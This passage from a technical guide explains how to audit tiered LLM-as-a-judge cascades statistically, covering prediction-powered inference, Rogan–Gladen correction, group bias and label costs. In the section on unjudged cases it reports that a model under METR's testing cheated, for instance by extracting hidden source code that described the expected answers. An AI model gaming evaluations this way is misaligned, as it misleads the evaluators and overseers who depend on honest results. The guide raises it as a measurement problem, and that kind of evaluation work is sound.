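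Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful here. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was miscalibrated on two sets of exam questions, but that grouping the questions by confidence still gave accuracy estimates with little bias. The confidence does need some relationship to error. JEV's confidence was unrelated to error on the learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, so a uniform sample would work just as well there.

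### Using the cheap verdicts in the estimate

Evaluators often want to know the true pass rate of the work rather than the number of errors. They can estimate it from trusted labels alone, but that ignores the cheap judge's verdicts, which are mostly right and already exist for every case. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both. It averages the cheap judge's verdicts over all cases, then corrects the result by the judge's average error on a random sample with trusted labels.

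Suppose the first tier passes 490 of its 700 kept cases, or 70%. The audit of 100 finds four good answers that the first tier failed and one bad answer that it passed. The net correction is three cases in 100, so the estimated pass rate is 73%, with a standard error of about two points. An estimate from the 100 trusted labels alone would have a standard error of about four points, and would need about 280 labels to be as precise.

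*Active inference* is the version of this method in which cases can have different selection probabilities. The estimate from Zrnic and Candès is

θ = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ],

where *n* is the number of cases, *f*ᵢ is the cheap verdict on case *i* and *Y*ᵢ is the trusted label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The term ξᵢ is 1 if the case is in the audit and 0 otherwise, so unaudited cases contribute only their cheap verdict. If every case has the same selection probability, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference.

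*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) tested active inference on texts that people had already labeled for politeness, political leaning and views on global warming. GPT-4o labeled every text and stated its confidence. The system collected human labels in batches and used them to estimate how GPT-4o's confidence related to its errors. It then used that estimate to set the probability of selecting each text for the next batch.

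Across five estimates, 500 human labels chosen this way were as informative as 650 to 2,100 human labels used alone. Choosing texts uniformly and relying fully on GPT-4o's labels worked less well. In one politeness task, 500 human labels were then only as informative as about 416 used alone, so the AI labels made the estimate worse. To avoid this, the researchers multiply each AI label in the formula by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the estimated error. If the AI labels are useless, the number goes to 0 and only the human labels count.

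They also tried using only GPT-4o's labels. The resulting 90% confidence intervals should have contained the right value in about 90 of 100 trials. For the headlines about global warming, none of them did, and the estimated relationship was in the wrong direction. This was also the task on which GPT-4o agreed with people most. An audit is therefore still needed when overall agreement is high, because a small number of errors in the same direction can reverse a conclusion.

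The method works only if the evaluator controls which cases get labels and the cases come from a stable population. A company that can't get labels for certain customers or languages doesn't meet the first condition. Labels can also differ in price. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for dividing a budget between a cheap rater and a trusted one, and finds that these rules save the most when cases vary a lot in difficulty.

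### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

An evaluator who already knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its pass rate without a new audit. Rogan and Gladen (1978) worked out the formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let θ be the true share of good answers, *q*₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then

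*p* = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, the judge passes 60%, and the formula corrects this to 50%. If 90% are good, it passes only 84%. The judge therefore overrates chatbots that give good answers less than 75% of the time and underrates those that do so more often.

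We can treat a cascade as one judge in this formula. The cascade in the 10,000-output example marks 1.35% of outputs as harmful. With a recall of 67.5% and no false alarms, the formula gives 0.0135/0.675, which is the true rate of 2%. But when harm is this rare, the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the cascade raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless outputs, the same 1.35% would imply a true rate of about 1.3%. Estimating the recall also requires an audit of unflagged outputs.

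The correction can make estimates much less precise. Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They also worked out when the corrected estimate has less random error than an estimate made directly from the same human labels. A judge that recognizes good and bad answers equally well needs at least 85% accuracy, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for less random error, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

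*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has less random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But prediction-powered inference needs labels that represent the current cases. Suppose Lee and colleagues' example judge was calibrated when 75% of answers were good, and is now used when 50% are good. Its two kinds of mistake canceled out during calibration, so prediction-powered inference leaves the judge's estimate of 60% unchanged. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50% if *q*₁ and *q*₀ haven't changed.

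Prediction-powered or active inference is therefore the better choice for a new audit of a cascade's own cases. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is useful between audits, when only the share of good answers has changed.

The assumption that *q*₁ and *q*₀ stay the same often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when judging those from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, a one-point error in the raw pass rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. A report that uses the correction should therefore give *J* and its confidence interval for each system under test.

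### When the auditor shares the errors

All these estimates treat the trusted judge's labels as correct. If that judge is another AI model, it may make the same errors it is supposed to find. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this overlap in errors was greatest among the verdicts a gate would keep.

Suppose the fallback judge in the 1,000-case example audits all 700 kept cases. It shares 20 of the first tier's 35 errors, so it finds only the other 15. It also wrongly flags eight correct verdicts. The audit therefore reports 23 errors, which is plausible, but about a third of them aren't errors, and it misses most of the real ones. Labeling more cases with the same judge would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

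An AI auditor can still help if people check its work. In the same example, people could label all 23 cases on which the two judges disagree and a random 77 of the 677 on which they agree. They would find all 15 errors in the first group and about two in the second, each of which counts as 8.8 errors. The estimate is again 35 errors, with a standard error of about 12 instead of the 14 from a simple random sample of 100. The improvement is small for 700 extra calls to a strong judge because most of the errors are on cases where the judges agree.

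The value of the extra calls depends on how well the AI auditor separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which *J* also measures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* likewise finds that an AI verifier can be highly accurate without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 95% of kept verdicts are right, an auditor that approves them all is 95% accurate but finds no errors.

The source of trusted labels should depend on what makes a verdict right:

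- **Executable checks** are best when the answer has a testable result, such as a program that must run, a total that must add up or a record that must exist. They don't share a language model's habits of judgment. They can still reject good work, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified did, so a person should read a sample of the failures.
- **Human labels** are necessary when the standard is human opinion, such as tone or preference, and when an error could do serious harm. For medicine or law, the people need the relevant expertise.
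- **An AI auditor alone** is enough for finding examples of errors to fix. It can support an estimate only after people have measured its error rates on kept cases.

Human auditors make mistakes too, and false alarms matter most when real errors are rare. If a reader wrongly calls 1% of harmless outputs harmful, the 10% audit of unflagged outputs would produce about nine false alarms in addition to the five real errors, and the estimate of missed harmful outputs would rise from 50 to 143. A second reader should therefore check every output that the first reader called harmful, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of those the first reader approved, to catch overlooked errors.

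## Checking whether gate errors distort comparisons

A cascade can make few hidden errors and still rank two chatbots in the wrong order, because the ranking depends on which chatbot's answers the errors affect. Comparisons between languages, writing styles or groups of people have the same weakness. An evaluator therefore needs a separate error rate for each side of a comparison.

### When errors shrink a gap and when they reverse it

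Suppose a cascade wrongly fails 5% of good answers and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. Two models that truly pass 70% and 72% of tasks then score 68.0% and 69.8%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, which is 2 multiplied by Youden's *J* (here 0.9). Equal error rates shrink every gap by the same factor, but they can't change the order of the models unless *J* is negative. The evaluator needs about a quarter more cases to detect the smaller gap.

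Suppose a format check ends the review of any answer it can't parse. It rejects 2% of model A's correct answers and 8% of model B's, perhaps because B often writes fractions in another notation.

| 10,000 tasks per model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 7,000 (70%) | 7,200 (72%) |
| Correct but rejected | 140 | 576 |
| Reported as correct | 6,860 (68.6%) | 6,624 (66.2%) |

B is two points better, but A appears to lead by 2.4 points. The check is right on about 96.4% of all the answers, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Adding tasks would only make the false lead look more significant, and it is already more than three standard errors from zero. A appears to lead once the check rejects more than about 4.7% of B's correct answers.

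Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If a model's true pass rate is *p*, and the system passes a share α of its bad answers and fails a share β of its good ones, the model's *signed error* is

*b* = α(1 − *p*) − β*p*.

The reported gap differs from the true gap by the difference between the two signed errors. In the example, A's signed error is −1.4 points and B's is −5.8, so the reported gap shifts by 4.4 points in A's favor.

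In a cascade, a model's signed error is the average of the tiers' signed errors, weighted by the share of its cases that each tier settles. If those shares differ between two models, the comparison can be distorted even when each tier has the same signed error for both. Suppose the first tier lowers every model's score by 4 points on the cases it keeps, and the fallback judge has no bias. If the gate escalates 20% of model A's cases and 60% of model B's, A loses 3.2 points overall and B loses 1.6.

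### A format check that reordered a leaderboard

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a real case from the company's public ranking of open models, which included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. A model had to end its response with a set sentence, from which software extracted the answer. If the model introduced its answer in other words, the software usually found nothing and marked the answer wrong.

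The company replaced the software with a more flexible checker, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but the gains were uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put answers in a typeset box that the old software couldn't read. The top 20 for mathematics changed greatly, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

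In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user of the site, ChuckMcSneed, had already questioned one model's low score. The leaderboard's staff replied that the check didn't count answers in the wrong format, even if the mathematics was right. That rule would be fair in a test of following instructions, but most readers of a mathematics ranking want to know which model is better at mathematics. Hugging Face first found the problem because Qwen's scores were unusually low compared with those its developers had reported. A less prominent model might have had no outside score to compare with.

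The new checker also rejects some correct answers. In a manual audit, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify rejected a correct ¼ because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language were the main reason another rule-based checker rejected correct answers, ahead of formatting and notation. Comparisons between models that answer in different languages or styles are therefore especially risky when a checker like these is the gate.

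### How an average hides a weak group

As with the English and Welsh cases earlier, a guarantee can hold on average even when agreement is low in one group, and it may fail if that group grows. Suppose the first tier keeps 1,000 cases and its target is 90% agreement with people.

| | Kept cases | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| Smaller group | 200 | 70% | 60 |
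| Total | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The system meets its target, although a fifth of the kept cases contain 60% of the errors. If that group grows to two fifths of the kept cases, agreement falls to 85% even if the judge stays the same.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when the mixture of easy and hard questions changes. Small language models answered multiple-choice questions and abstained when unsure, with a single threshold meant to keep errors below 10%. After a moderate shift in the mixture, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect, but the failure persisted when they used another model's scores.

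Their baseline may be part of the problem. Even without a shift, one model exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, compared with the intended 5%. The procedure tests 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes. Jung and colleagues avoid this shortcut by stopping at the first failure.

### Why a stricter gate can make a group worse off

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that confidence gates can widen gaps between groups. They studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. In each of their five datasets, some feature usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In the chest X-ray dataset, that feature is a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat fluid around the lungs. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

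The researchers divided each dataset into groups by the true answer and the misleading feature. They then made the gate stricter and tracked accuracy on the group that had scored worst without one.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy under a stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
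| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Medical device in the X-ray | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a gate that kept half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

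A gate can lower accuracy when the least confident verdicts are right about half the time. In a group with 90 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, a gate that removes five of each raises accuracy to 94%. In a group with 40 right and 60 wrong, a gate that removes 20 of each leaves 20 right out of 60, and accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, a stricter gate raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

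A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind the others. The researchers compared each gate with a hypothetical one that made as many right and as many wrong verdicts but spread them over the groups at random. The real gates did substantially worse on the worst group, because too many of the errors in that group were made with high confidence.

These results don't show how common the problem is, because earlier work had found that models relied on misleading features in all five datasets, and the classifiers are much older than today's AI judges. The researchers also found that a stricter gate improved results for every group when the models were trained with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. But this method needs group labels during training, and a company that rents a judge from a vendor usually can't retrain it.

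### Tests on AI judges and routers

Researchers have published few tests of this kind on AI judges. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that JEV's confident verdicts were wrong much more often when the worse answer was more elaborate. A gate that keeps those verdicts favors models that write elaborately.

Crayton tested a full tiered scorer, but used it to compare prompts rather than models. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. The scorer had to detect whether a response made an unsupported claim. Rules scored the clear responses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the ambiguous ones.

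On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (one error in 38 responses) to 33.3% under another (seven in 21). These samples are small, and a test across all six prompts did not find a significant difference.

A second test on matched cases was more informative. Crayton took 300 combinations of model and question and compared a neutral follow-up with one that claimed certainty. The follow-up that claimed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points when measured with the tiered scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured with a reference judge, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both scorers. Because the reference judge was also a language model, Mistral Large 3, the test shows that the two scorers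 disagree about the size of the effect, but human labels would be needed to determine which is closer to the truth.

A cascade can also treat groups differently before any judge reads a case. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) studied a router that sends short questions to weak models and long ones to strong models. On 37,704 sentences by learners of English, the router sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version 1,272 times, and to a stronger one 474 times. Learners often leave out small words such as articles, which makes their sentences shorter. The router also sent questions in African American English and Indian English to weaker models more often than to stronger ones.

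Choosing the wrong model did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the answers. The models themselves were the larger problem. The strongest, a version of Claude, answered 60.2% of questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger tier treats all groups equally.

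Operators of large cascades could easily run such checks. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues) describes a Walmart system that has judged over 150 million matches between searches and products. The paper reports 91.2% accuracy on the 74.5% of cases that the first tier decides and 79.2% on the 7.1% that reach the last step, but gives no figures by type of search. The last step breaks ties by choosing the most favorable rating, which could inflate the score of a search engine that produces more ambiguous matches than another.

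### Cases that nobody judges

When a system abstains on the hardest cases, as Jung and colleagues' does, its score covers only the easier ones. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is unsure, and it too abstains if it is still unsure after searching.

Abstentions can be common. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges answer "N/A" when they could not properly evaluate a response, and two of the judges did so almost half the time on one type of altered case. The paper reports the abstention rate alongside the scores, as every evaluation that allows abstentions should.

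Suppose two chatbots each attempt 1,000 tasks.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged | 900 | 700 |
| Passed | 720 | 595 |
| Score on judged cases | 80% | 85% |
| Every unjudged case fails | 72% | 59.5% |
| Every unjudged case passes | 82% | 89.5% |

B leads by 5 points on the judged cases. The last two rows show the lowest and highest scores each chatbot could have if the existing verdicts are right. The ranges overlap widely, so the evaluation hasn't established which chatbot is better. If half of each chatbot's unjudged cases passed, A would score 77% and B 74.5%.

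The bounds require no assumption about the unjudged cases, and the gap between them always equals the share of cases left unjudged. A few labels narrow the range quickly. If people judged a random 100 of B's 300 unjudged cases and passed 50, B's estimated score would be 74.5%, plus or minus about 2.4 points.

A real example comes from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it found many runs where the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative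 long tasks were left with no data. METR considers none of these figures robust. If it had published only the 71-hour figure, readers could not have seen how much the estimate depended on how those runs were counted.

### The checks, in order

1. Compare the escalation rates. The evaluator calculates the share of cases escalated for each model, language and type of task, along with the share left unjudged. This takes no labels. A large difference isn't proof of bias, since one model's answers may be harder to judge, but it identifies where to spend labels.

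2. Estimate the errors on kept cases. Each model and each important group needs its own random audit sample. The evaluator should count false passes and false failures separately, because they can cancel in the total.

3. Estimate the final error. This adds the fallback judge's mistakes on escalated cases. The difference between two models' signed errors is the distortion in their comparison. If some cases have no verdict, the report should also give the bounds.

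4. Set separate thresholds where there are enough labels. A group with many confident errors needs a stricter threshold, or no first tier at all. It is usually more practical to set thresholds by language or type of task than by model, since a new model would otherwise need its own labels before anyone could score it.

5. Rerun close comparisons with the fallback judge on every case. It has already judged the escalated ones, so only the kept cases cost anything. If each of two models has 700 kept cases, the rerun costs about $17 at GPT-6 Astra's price. A comparison is close if the gap is smaller than the distortion that the audit can't rule out.

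Rerunning the comparison with only the fallback judge removes any distortion from the gate but not the fallback judge's own bias. If the ranking changes, people should label a sample of the cases on which the cascade and the fallback judge disagree. If the ranking stays the same, the cascade and the fallback judge may still share a bias, so an important decision also needs human labels on some outputs from both of the models being compared.

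Correcting both models' scores with judge error rates measured on only one of them saves labels, but Fiedler found that it can reverse a comparison. On the biology questions, where *J* differed greatly between the two models, this shared correction put the worse model ahead with high confidence. He advises caution with near-ties even when the two values of *J* look similar.

### What the checks cost in labels

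In the format-check example, an evaluator who reads a random sample of all answers needs about 290 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that the check treats the models differently. Every error in that example is a wrongly rejected answer, so an evaluator who reads only rejected answers needs about 95 per model. At the 50 cents per label that Rokon and colleagues report for Walmart's trained raters, the 190 labels for both models cost $95, though experts in medicine or law would cost far more.

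Detecting smaller differences takes many more labels. Crayton calculates that about 20 true negatives per prompt would be enough to detect a difference as large as that between 2.6% and 33.3%, but that detecting a 10-point difference at rates of 20% to 30% would take 292. Correcting the scores takes even more labels. With 48 labeled responses per prompt, a corrected difference of 3.2 points had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

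Separate thresholds can also reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues set thresholds by difficulty, violations of the error limit fell to zero in 500 trials for two of their three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 and 37 percentage points. In a cascade, the unanswered questions would go to the fallback judge, raising the cost. Li and colleagues, however, found that setting a threshold for each benchmark was both safer and cheaper than using a single threshold for all of them.

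*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves exact guarantees for groups that don't overlap, using only each group's own calibration cases to set its threshold. This makes small groups difficult, because evidence from large groups can't be used for them. Salem and colleagues require at least 30 calibration cases per group, which is very few. If a 5% chance of failure is split equally among five groups, a group needs 44 kept cases with no errors to establish an error rate below 10%.

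### Mistaking noise for bias

Dividing the results into many groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a judge has the same 5% error rate in each of 20 languages, and an auditor labels 40 kept cases in each. There is a 63% chance that at least one language will show an error rate of 12.5% or more, and a 94% chance that at least one will show no errors. If the auditor reported only those two languages, the judge would appear to have a large bias even though its true error rate is the same in all 20.

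The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among them. If a group still looks bad, a fresh sample from it will usually show whether the problem is real. Until then, if the group is small and the fallback judge is known to be better on it, sending all of its cases to that judge is a precaution that takes little extra work.

The opposite mistake is to treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that the groups are equal. With 40 cases per language, a significance test would often miss a judge that made twice as many errors in one language as in another. The report should give each group's error count and interval, so that readers can tell a group with a low error rate from one with too few labels to estimate the rate well.
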